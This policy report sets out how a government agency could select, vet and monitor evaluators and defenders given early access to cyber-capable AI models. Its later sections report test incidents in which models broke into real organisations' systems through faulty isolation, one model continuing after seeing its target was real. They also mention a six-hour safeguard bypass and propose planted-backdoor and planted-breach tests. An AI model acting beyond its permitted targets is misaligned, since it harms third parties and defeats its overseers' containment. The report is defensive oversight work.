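| Ability to act on findings | "Has a mature patching process" | Operator: "Installed at least nine of its last ten urgent patches within seven days." Evaluator: "Will report serious findings within two days to an official who can act on them" | Operator: dated maintenance records. Evaluator: a reporting plan with names |
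| Public benefit reached | "Serves the public interest" | "States how many people depend on the repairs or findings, and how many of them would otherwise go without" | Customer or patient figures; a list of organisations that will receive the results |
| Accountability | "Accepts responsibility for proper use" | "Names one executive who answers for the access, logs every session, reports misuse within 24 hours and lets the agency inspect the logs" | Signed terms and a sample log |

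### Need and competence

Nearly every organisation would benefit from a better model, so the bad wording on need excludes nobody. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that applicants name a specific function that early access would serve. That is an improvement, but a consultant could write such a statement for any applicant. A trial with an existing model is harder to fake, and it also fits the aim of the American scheme. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework applies only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). A hospital that hasn't yet repaired the flaws an older model can find should start with the older model. If small hospitals can't each spare someone to run a trial, their sector body could run one for all of them.

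Competence is harder to judge because there is no agreed exam for evaluators. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems get more complex. California is still considering whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts that question, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

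An agency can still check the quality of an organisation's work. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires an evaluation's author to supply a log showing that a person or a frontier model completed at least one of its tasks. A broken task that nobody can complete gives every model a score of zero, which looks like evidence that the models are safe. The author should also run the evaluation on a frontier model and check the logs for tool failures and other faults that would lower the model's score. Two assessors can open the same file and see whether it contains the log of a completed task, so this requirement is a better model for a criterion than a list of prizes or famous clients.

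An agency could draw its criteria for evaluation methods from the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, so evaluators that followed its guidance would be easier to compare with those in other countries.

The competence criterion counts work on open-weight models so that newcomers can build the record they need. If the agency counted only evaluations of closed frontier models, it would admit mainly the few organisations that developers had already given access.

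### Security and independence

The Federation asks for "sufficient security capacity", but two assessors could have different attackers in mind. The agency should set the requirement according to what a thief would get. A testing firm that receives a model without safeguards needs stronger protection than a bank that uses the ordinary version through the developer's servers. A certificate may cover an office that will never use the model, so the table's wording refers to the people and systems that will.

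Some published wording on independence is already fairly precise. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that more than 200 researchers signed, asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no other significant commercial business with them, and take no payment that depends on their findings. An assessor can check the last condition by reading a contract. But "owned" and "significant" need numbers, because assessors might disagree about whether a 20% shareholding counts as ownership.

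The wording also needs to specify what time period it covers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist in the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the developer a month ago, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. The agency can decide separately which of these ties should exclude an applicant, but it needs to know about them first.

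An evaluator's independence depends partly on the terms of its access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks whether participants in a joint test can publish, replicate and continue the work. A university laboratory with no financial ties could be unable to do any of these if another organisation controlled the model and the computers. The agency should then change the terms of access, since nothing in the laboratory's application would solve the problem.

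Defenders need a looser rule, because a large bank may well buy services from the developer whose model it wants. The Federation proposes that a commercial relationship with the developer should neither disqualify an applicant nor be the basis for choosing it. Two assessors could apply this rule by deleting every mention of the relationship from the file and checking whether the applicant still qualifies.

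### Repairs, public benefit and accountability

A single rule on speed won't suit every defender. Under the order, companies would use AI to find flaws, software makers would write patches, and infrastructure operators would install them, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. A software maker's speed should be measured from the confirmation of a flaw to the release of a patch, and an operator's from the release of the patch to its installation.

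The table sets a limit for nine patches out of ten because a median can hide long delays. An operator that installed six patches in two days each and four in 90 days each would have a median of two days, but the four slow patches would still have left attackers three months to get in.

The Federation wants the security benefit of a partner's access to match the commercial advantage the partner gains. The aim is sensible, since the government would otherwise be giving some companies a lead over their competitors. But assessors would have to compare safer hospitals with extra profits, and the criterion includes no method for doing so. It would be easier to limit the commercial advantage in the access agreement and assess the security benefit separately.

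Counting people is more objective, but it's easy to count the wrong ones. If a hospital group has 2 million patients but will get most of its patches from a software maker with early access, the agency should count only the patients whose records depend on the group's own repairs, perhaps 300,000. For an evaluator, the benefit depends on whether other people can use its findings. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends sharing as much as possible by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible.

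Accountability can conflict with independence. A developer may want to read an evaluator's logs to make sure nobody misuses the model, but the logs also contain the test questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. It would be better for the evaluator to keep the logs and for the agency to inspect them. Evaluators should also report the conditions they worked under. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for this, covering the auditors' expertise, how they were chosen, their pay and conflicts of interest, and the access, computing power and time they had.

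### Four published sets compared

Four published documents cover parts of this subject, but they were written for different tasks, so an agency that chooses both evaluators and defenders can't adopt any of them in full.

The Federation's four criteria, from Mingyan (Iris) Liu's memo of October 2026, fit defenders best. A trusted partner would need a record of significant contributions to a critical infrastructure sector and a specific use for the model. It would also have to be secure enough to protect its access, offer a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage, and oversee and log its use of the model. NIST would publish the criteria after public comment, and officials would periodically re-evaluate partners. A laboratory that tests models for biological risks could fail the first criterion because it has never worked with a power company or a hospital. The criteria also leave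 out technical skill and speed of repair, so a respected utility that takes three months to install a patch could qualify.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides for external evaluators, and the AI Office is developing a way to score them. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* divides the criteria into qualification (expertise in the relevant risk and skill in evaluation) and independence (freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence). The experts suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change. The Commission's summary does not mention influence from a rival developer.

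AEF-1 covers how an evaluator carries out a particular piece of work. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published it in December 2025 as a standard with a checklist. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio, a member that helped write AEF-1, describes its five headings as sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. An unskilled team could meet all five if it disclosed its poor methods. AEF-1 rules out control by the developer under test, but Bak-Coleman notes that it requires only disclosure if a rival developer owns part of the evaluator. He also objects that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, although medicine and other fields have long experience with conflicts of interest.

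Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

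An agency therefore can't ask whether an applicant "is AAL-2", but it can ask which levels of audit the applicant has completed. An excellent auditor may have completed only AAL-1 audits because no company gave it deeper access. The paper's separate advice on auditors is more useful for selection. It recommends broad expertise, disclosure of financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. Where one organisation lacks the expertise, several can form a consortium.

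In the table, a dash means that the published description has no comparable criterion.

| Criterion | Federation of American Scientists | European Commission | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | A specific function for the model | — | — | — |
| Competence | A record in a critical sector, but no test of technical skill | Expertise in the risk; evaluation skill | Disclosure of methods, but no test of skill | Expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance |
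| Security | Enough to protect access | — | Limits on publishing sensitive material | Secure handling of non-public information |
| Independence | Ties to the developer can't be the reason for selection | No influence from the developer | No control by the developer under test; disclosure of other ties | Disclosure, waiting periods, standard contract terms |
| Ability to act | — | — | — | — |
| Public benefit | In line with commercial advantage | — | — | — |
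| Accountability | Oversight and logs | — | Disclosure of access, funding and redactions | Standard reports; possible loss of accreditation |

All four try to limit the developer's influence, although the Federation does so only by excluding customer relationships as a reason for selection. None includes a criterion for how fast an organisation repairs flaws, which is the most important fact about a defender. This omission is understandable in the three written for evaluators and auditors, but serious in the Federation's list.

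### Weights and a worked example

Some criteria should be pass-or-fail, because in a weighted total an applicant can make up for a dangerous weakness with strengths elsewhere. If security counted for 20% of the total, an applicant with 1 out of 10 for security and 10 for everything else would score 8.2. It would probably win a place despite being an easy target for theft. Accountability should also be pass-or-fail, because skill doesn't make up for a refusal to keep logs.

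The weights for the other criteria depend on the organisation's job. An evaluator produces findings that other people have to believe, so competence and independence should count most. Its ability to act matters little once it has a plan for reporting serious findings. The value of a defender, such as a bank, comes from its repairs and the number of people they protect. Nobody relies on the bank's opinion of the model, so its ties to the developer matter less.

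Suppose an agency has one place left and three invented applicants:

- a non-profit evaluator that specialises in cyber tests and runs no important systems
- a large bank that patches quickly but has never tested a model for anyone else
- a security firm that tests models and also protects 400 hospitals, and in which a rival of the model's developer owns a 20% share

The agency first checks that each applicant has a named task, meets the security requirements and accountability terms, and has no developer that controls it or has a say in appointing its directors. The bank passes. The non-profit fails at first because it takes three hours to cut off a contractor's login in a drill, but it changes its system and passes a second drill. The security firm passes because the rival neither controls it nor has a seat on its board, though a rule against any shareholding above 10% would have excluded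 it.

The assessors then score each applicant from 0 to 10 on the remaining criteria. They use the same scores for both jobs and change only the weights.

| Criterion | Evaluator weight | Defender weight | Non-profit | Bank | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 15% | 20% | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Competence | 35% | 15% | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Independence | 30% | 5% | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Ability to act | 5% | 35% | 2 | 9 | 7 |
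| Public benefit | 15% | 25% | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| **Total as evaluator** | | | **7.90** | **5.60** | **6.50** |
| **Total as defender** | | | **5.35** | **7.40** | **7.10** |

The non-profit ranks first, the security firm second and the bank last under the evaluator weights, and the defender weights reverse this order.

An agency that hadn't decided what the place was for might average the two sets of weights. The security firm would then win with 6.80, ahead of the non-profit with 6.63 and the bank with 6.50, although it is second best at both jobs and has the most awkward owner of the three. The agency should hold a separate competition for each job, even if the same organisations enter both.

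The agency shouldn't rely much on small gaps between totals. The bank leads the security firm by 0.30 when both are scored as defenders, but if a second assessor gave the bank 8 instead of 9 for its ability to act, its total would fall to 7.05 and the firm would lead. Before using the scores, the agency should find out how far its assessors usually differ. It should treat applicants as tied when the gap between them is smaller than that. It could then admit both if the risk allowed, or choose the one whose sector has no partner yet.

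### Gaming and secrecy

Officials may object that applicants will learn from published criteria how to look good. A testing firm could split one evaluation into two reports to meet a minimum of two. An operator that knew the agency would examine its last ten urgent patches could apply those ten quickly and neglect the rest. Brundage and colleagues also warn that audit criteria need protection against gaming.

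Some of this behaviour is harmless or even useful. If a hospital buys physical security keys only because the criteria require them, its logins are still safer. The Federation relies on this effect when it argues that published standards would let a firm judge whether it is eligible and work towards meeting them. Gaming does harm when an applicant can improve its score without improving anything else, and an agency can often choose a measure that makes this difficult. For example, it could pick ten urgent patches at random from the past year and check how quickly the operator installed each one. To score well, the operator would have to install nearly all its urgent patches quickly.

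Designers of AI tests face the same problem, so they hold back some questions. MINT Research reports that MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, built reserve sets of prompts for its AILuminate benchmark so that it can rotate them. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on its other tasks. A model that does much better on the tasks outsiders have seen may have learned them in advance. A selecting agency could likewise announce that evaluators must complete a practical exercise on an older model, publish last year's exercise as a sample, and keep the new one secret.

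The objection about secrets is strongest for the classified benchmark that determines which models the scheme covers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. But the criteria for partners are separate, and the order doesn't classify them. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from a rule that partners must install urgent patches within a week.

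A few details could reveal sensitive information. If an agency suddenly gave extra points to operators of one brand of water pump controller, a careful reader might guess that the new model could break into those controllers. Intelligence about an applicant's foreign owners would also have to stay secret. Canada's institute takes a similar approach to publishing evaluations, which AISI describes as "selective disclosure". Evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold items such as cyber datasets and insights into jailbreaks.

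One compromise is to publish the criteria and classify the thresholds. A water company would know that the agency looks at its patching speed, but not whether the limit was five days or ten. This would protect the few sensitive figures and make it harder for companies to aim for the bare minimum. It would also leave a rejected company unsure whether it had missed the limit by one day or fifty, and allow officials to change the limit once they had seen who applied. Hickok and Liu both raise this problem with the classified benchmark.

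Secret weights would be worse, because an official could adjust them in private to favour one applicant and present the choice as the result of a neutral calculation. In the worked example, changing the weights was enough to make any of the three applicants win. An agency should publish the weights along with the criteria and the evidence it will accept. It should classify a threshold only when it can explain, at least to someone with a security clearance, what an adversary would learn from it.

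Before opening applications, the agency could give an outside official with the necessary clearance a dated copy of the thresholds that stay secret. The Government Accountability Office would be a natural choice, but Hickok notes that the order gives it no role and doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress. The agency could also tell each rejected applicant which criterion it failed and whether it came close to meeting it.

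The Federation of American Scientists estimates that writing and publishing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, and maintaining them would cost less than $1 million a year. The $2.5 million would pay for five to ten staff at NIST, the handling of public comments, and consultation with the NSA and CISA. It equals a quarter of CAISI's annual budget, so NIST would probably need extra money.

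## Checking applicants before and after admission

Vetting checks whether an applicant's claims are true and whether the applicant can do what it promises. An agency should start with the quick checks that can rule an applicant out. It would confirm who the applicant is and who owns it, look for foreign control, and check the staff who will use the model. It would then inspect where the model will run, set a practical test, call references, and make a decision that expires on a fixed date. Most of this must happen before a model arrives, because a background investigation alone can take longer than the 30-day review window.

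The administration has published no procedure for checking trusted partners before or after admission. The nearest American precedents come from defence contracting, cloud computing and laboratory testing.

### Identity, ownership and foreign control

The agency first needs the name of the legal entity that will sign the agreement, which may not be the entity that uses the model. A testing firm might sign through its American company and run the tests from a subsidiary abroad. The applicant should list its owners, and their owners, up to the people or funds at the top. Officials can then check those names against the government's sanctions and export-control lists.

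The United States has detailed rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) for companies that handle classified information. They are part of the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency applies them to most contractors. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to influence the company's management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work.

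The company reports its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. It must disclose directors and senior managers who aren't US citizens, debts to foreigners, and any foreign holding of 5% or more in a class of its shares. It must also disclose whether it gets 5% or more of its income from one foreign source, or 30% or more from all foreign sources combined. A company that reaches any of these percentages gets a closer look but can still get a clearance.

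The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has. If the owner has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a formal board resolution to keep it away from classified work may be enough. If it has a board seat but not control, the company can sign a security control agreement, which adds cleared American directors and limits what the owner may see. A company under foreign control needs stronger terms, such as a proxy agreement, in which the owner hands nearly all its voting power to cleared US citizens.

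If these rules applied to early access, they would catch a testing firm whose largest investor is a foreign state fund, or one that depends on a single foreign customer. But they cover only companies that need classified information, which most hospitals and banks don't. Congress has already told the Defense Department to look at foreign ownership in many unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, so an agency would have a precedent for using the form more widely.

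The form would not reveal that an American rival of the developer owned a fifth of the applicant, because the stake is not foreign. It could also miss a contractor abroad who runs the applicant's servers but owns no shares. The agency should therefore ask separately who can log in to the systems involved, and from which countries.

### Staff and clearances

A security clearance is permission to see classified information. Before granting one, investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and other signs that the person might be dishonest or vulnerable to pressure. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the person and show that the job requires a clearance.

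Staff at an evaluator that works with classified tests will need clearances. An engineer using a commercial model to repair a hospital's login server probably won't, and requiring one would exclude nearly every small defender. The agency can instead check the identity and employment of each named user at these organisations, and require the partner to remove a login on the day someone leaves. A clearance also isn't evidence of technical skill, since an honest engineer can still connect a test machine to the wrong network.

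### Foreign staff and allied organisations

In June 2026, an export-control directive with a strict nationality rule led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Under a similar rule, a testing firm with five foreign engineers on a team of twelve might have to turn down the work.

American law also generally forbids employers to hire based on citizenship, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. If the agency wants only citizens to use a model, it should put the requirement in a document with legal force. If an official only asks informally, the partner could have to choose between losing access and risking a discrimination claim.

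Nationality is a crude guide to risk. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), is American. A rule admitting only US citizens would accept him and exclude most of his colleagues. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI would lose such help if the rule excluded the institute.

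The United States already has security agreements with many allies for classified work, under which each government vouches for its own cleared people and buildings. It can use the same arrangement to check applicants from allied governments. Britain could vouch for UK AISI's staff, and the American agency could still ask for a technical check of the test network. Private firms in allied countries are harder to check because their home governments may never have vetted them. The agency could ask the home government to check a firm's owners and key staff before considering the firm.

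### The place where the model will run

The one widely reported case of unauthorised access to a restricted model involved a developer's supplier. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), relying on Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had used the model continuously since that day without carrying out cyberattacks. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

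Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The company did not confirm that the access had occurred, and the details come from Bloomberg's reporting.

If the account is right, perfect vetting of the Glasswing members would not have stopped the group, because the group got in through a supplier. An agency should ask both the partner and the developer which outside firms can access the model. It should also visit the site, or watch by video, while the applicant shows who can log in and cuts off one user's access.

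An evaluator needs a further check because its tests can do damage even if nobody steals anything. The model may run without its usual safeguards and with instructions to attack. Isolation of the test environment is then the main protection for everyone else.

### The evaluations that reached real organisations

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached real systems during tests overseen by Irregular, the security firm that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation.

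The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a closed network and were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. One reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another incident, harmful code written by a model ran on 15 real systems.

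The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither company noticed them until Anthropic began its search on 23 July. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account. When the models saw signs that a target was real, the newest one stopped but the oldest carried on. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases, but they are enough to show that an evaluator can't rely on the model to notice a hole in the network and stay inside.

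Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a fictional company in one exercise had the same name as a real website, a match that a background check had missed. The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves thousands of simulations or more. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and that the firm fixed the problem the same day.

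UK AISI's incident in July had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents had a list of permitted targets but no explicit rules on how to use the open internet. UK AISI counted 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. It noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI six days later.

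Asking Irregular whether its test network was isolated would not have revealed the fault, because the firm believed that it was. An ownership check would have shown that Irregular was an Israeli firm with well-known venture capital investors, but it would not have revealed the fault either. Officials needed to ask narrower questions and get evidence that didn't depend on what the applicant believed.

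| What went wrong | What vetting should have asked | Evidence to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies wrongly believed the machines were offline | Who tests the connection before each run, and how? | A connection test from inside the test machine, signed by evaluator and developer |
| A fictional target shared a real website's name | When did you last check the invented names? | A dated check for each run |
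| UK AISI's agents had no clear rules for the open internet | What may the agent contact, and what have you told it about everything else? | A list of permitted addresses and the exact instructions |
| Some breaches went unnoticed for about three months | Who watches the tests as they run? | A timed drill with a planted breach |
| Evaluations had to be finished in two or three days | Which checks do you skip when time is short? | A minimum checklist and a contractual right to delay |

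The connection test is the cheapest item in the table and would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents. It would not have helped UK AISI, which knew that its agents were online. Irregular and UK AISI both argue that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, which is fair because real attackers use the internet. An agency shouldn't reject an evaluator for allowing this access, but it should expect a short list of permitted addresses and a person who can stop the run.

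### FedRAMP and delegated checks

A small agency can't inspect every applicant itself, but it could split the work between an outside assessor and an official who decides on approval, as FedRAMP does for cloud services. Traditionally, the cloud company hires an accredited assessor to test its service against a set list of controls based on NIST's standards. Other agencies can reuse the assessor's report, and the company has to keep supplying security data after approval.

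The Federation of American Scientists wants a similar division of labour for testing models, and the same arrangement would also suit vetting partners. One assessor could visit a bank and write a report for several developers and agencies to use. The official who admitted the bank would still be responsible for the decision.

The assessor checks only what is on the list. If an item read "the test network is isolated" and the assessor accepted a diagram as proof, Irregular could have passed. The list should require the assessor to try to connect. FedRAMP's method is better for checking a defender's logins and records, which look much the same in every bank, than for judging whether an evaluator can get a reliable result from an unfamiliar model.

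### Laboratory accreditation and known samples

Laboratories have long used accreditation to show that their results are right. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of laboratories that test materials or calibrate instruments, and approves it for particular tests. A laboratory approved to measure lead in water isn't automatically approved to measure it in paint. NIST runs one such accreditation programme.

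The standard also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where they can. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends out samples whose contents it knows and the laboratories don't. The organiser often scores each result as

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread expected among competent laboratories. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one at or beyond −3 or 3 is a failure. If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 has a z of 3.5 and fails.

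An AI equivalent could take several forms:

- **An altered model.** The agency trains a hidden behaviour into some copies of an open-weight model and leaves others alone. The evaluator has to say which are which.
- **A frozen model with a known score.** Several experienced teams measure a fixed model, and the applicant repeats the measurement.
- **A leaky test network.** The agency leaves an opening that leads to a harmless server it owns. The applicant should find the opening before starting the test.
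- **A set of logs with planted breaches.** The applicant has to find the few runs in which an agent left its permitted area.
- **Software with known flaws.** A defender has to find and repair them without reporting flaws in the parts that are sound.

The clearest test is whether an applicant can tell altered models from unaltered ones. If the agency flips a coin to decide whether to alter each of ten models, an applicant who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. The test needs unaltered models because otherwise an applicant could get full marks by calling every model suspicious.

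For a frozen model, the agency could use existing questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, developed with CAISI. Experts chose the questions, and the benchmark's developers kept them from models in advance. Suppose competent teams testing an older model on such a set get an average score of 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An applicant who reports 53% is 3.5 standard deviations below that average (z = −3.5) and may have set the model up badly.

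A high score is harder to interpret than in chemistry, where a water sample contains a fixed amount of lead, because a model's abilities have no agreed upper limit. An applicant who gets 67% from the same model also has a z-score of 3.5, but may have found a better way to use the model. The agency should examine the applicant's method before failing them for a high score.

The samples also become less useful as applicants learn the answers, and passing with an older model doesn't prove that an evaluator can contain a newer one. Still, an agency should build the leaky network exercise first because it is inexpensive, tests the failure that did real harm in 2026, and doesn't require an unreleased model.

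### References and the decision

Developers may know little about an evaluator's security, even though they are the obvious choice of referee. None of Irregular's four affected clients had publicly reported a problem with its test network until late July 2026, and before then any of them might have given it an excellent reference. The agency will learn more by asking referees what last went wrong, who discovered it and how soon the evaluator told them. If the applicant is a defender, a software maker that has sent it urgent patches is a better referee than a satisfied customer.

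The decision should name the model or class of models, the depth of access, the permitted users and where they will work. It should also have an expiry date. A year would be a reasonable maximum, with an earlier review if the partner changes owners, moves its test systems or asks for a much stronger model. Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may change as models improve. An approval based on last year's models could therefore be out of date even if nothing at the partner has changed.

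### Logs and spot checks

After admission, the developer's servers can record who used the model, when and how much. The partner should keep its own records of which task each session served. Someone has to read and compare the two sets of records, which can reveal a shared login or a user nobody recognises. In the reported Mythos case, the group apparently used the model for about two weeks.

Random spot checks work well for common faults but are likely to miss rare ones. An inspector who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of Anthropic's six runs. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have had to read about 55,000.

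The fault was much easier to find than its effects. A single attempt to reach an outside website from an affected machine would have exposed the open connection, whether or not a model had used it. Inspectors should therefore spend their time checking how partners set up their systems, and should use software to select the transcripts most worth reading. Irregular notes that ordinary security software flags almost everything in these logs, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. Any filter therefore has to distinguish permitted targets from all others.

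In October NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they include strict lists of permitted network addresses, a monitored gateway for all other necessary access, and "canaries", planted markers that reveal when an agent has strayed. A selecting agency could write these practices into its agreement with each evaluator, which would give it specific commitments to check.

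### Incident reports

The October practices define a reportable incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant action that breaks the operator's limits or controls. They also encourage organisations to share near misses. Even a blocked attempt can indicate what the model might try in the next test. The agency should set a deadline, in hours, for organisations to tell it, the developer and anyone whose systems the agent reached.

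The case of Irregular and its clients shows why the agency needs its own right to be told about problems. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the developers then informed the public separately, with Google last, in September. Irregular wrote that it had delayed its own account out of respect for its customers' disclosures. That may have been reasonable towards its customers, but a government that had just approved the firm to test another model should not have to wait for those disclosures.

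Officials should also specify what an incident report must contain. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, experts objected that Irregular's account gave no total number of incidents, no dates and no names of people responsible for the repairs. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". In the report on its own incident, UK AISI gave the number of events, the models and the times of detection, and promised an independent review. The agency could use that report as a template. Some details would have to stay out of the public version, but the agency should receive them.

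A fault may also be discovered months after a test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that clients then be able to find out whether their own runs used the faulty setup. The evaluator would need to record the software version, settings and approvals for every run. With such records, Irregular's other clients could have found out in a day whether the problem affected them. In August the firm declined to say publicly whether there were incidents beyond those its clients had announced.

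### Suspension and removal

Suspension should be quick and carry no finding of blame, because a partner that expects to lose access permanently if it reports an incident has a strong reason not to report it. The agreement could automatically suspend the affected work after any serious incident and let unrelated work continue. A bank that lost one employee's login might regain access within a day, while an evaluator whose agent reached a real company would first have to repair its test network.

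UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the changes were in place and that most evaluation work could restart. The National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work on these changes. When a private evaluator makes such repairs, someone outside the firm should also confirm them, ideally by trying to get out of the new test network.

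The agency should remove a partner only when it can no longer trust it. Hiding an incident, lying in the application, refusing an inspection or ignoring a suspension should normally be enough to justify removal, as should a change of ownership that creates problems the partner can't or won't fix. If there is a danger, the agency should cut off access first, then give its reasons and let the partner respond. It also has to make sure that the partner deletes any model outputs it isn't allowed to keep, while preserving the logs that investigators need.

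An agency will find it hard to suspend an evaluator if nobody else can do the work. Irregular tested models for four of the largest developers, so halting its work could have delayed safety tests at all four. The agency should have a second evaluator vetted and ready, even if that firm spends most of the year testing older models.

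## Conflicts of interest in the outside organisation

An evaluator with honest staff, known owners and a secure network can still have a reason to soften its findings. If the developer pays it, a harsh report may lose it a customer. Even an evaluator that no developer pays needs a developer to give it access to the next model. Defenders face a different temptation, because they can make money by learning what a new model can do before their competitors do.

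### How the conflicts arise

Payment by the developer under test can bias a report even if nobody offers a bribe, because the evaluator wants repeat business and the developer can go elsewhere. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

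A paying customer can also lower the quality of the work by pressing for speed or a low price. Irregular's chief executive partly blamed time pressure for the 2026 breaches.

Evaluators get their money in different ways. METR, a nonprofit, says it runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Irregular sells its tests to developers. Accenture and Anthropic both expect to fund their joint embedded evaluation programme. Taxes fund UK AISI, and federal sponsors fund the FFRDCs. Free credits create a weaker conflict of interest than a fee, but an evaluator that couldn't afford to run its tests without them still depends on the developer.

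A dispute over a mathematics test shows how late disclosure can do harm. Epoch AI, a research institute, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced a record score on it for its model o3, and Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing this earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders couldn't rule it out. Epoch's plan to hold back some problems from OpenAI addressed this doubt better than the disclosure did, because Epoch could then test models on problems the company had never seen.

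An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for future access. METR admitted to this pressure in its report on the Hugging Face attack. Unlike an accountant, who can look for a new client among thousands of companies, an evaluator of unreleased American models has about five developers to choose from, so losing one could end a large part of its work.

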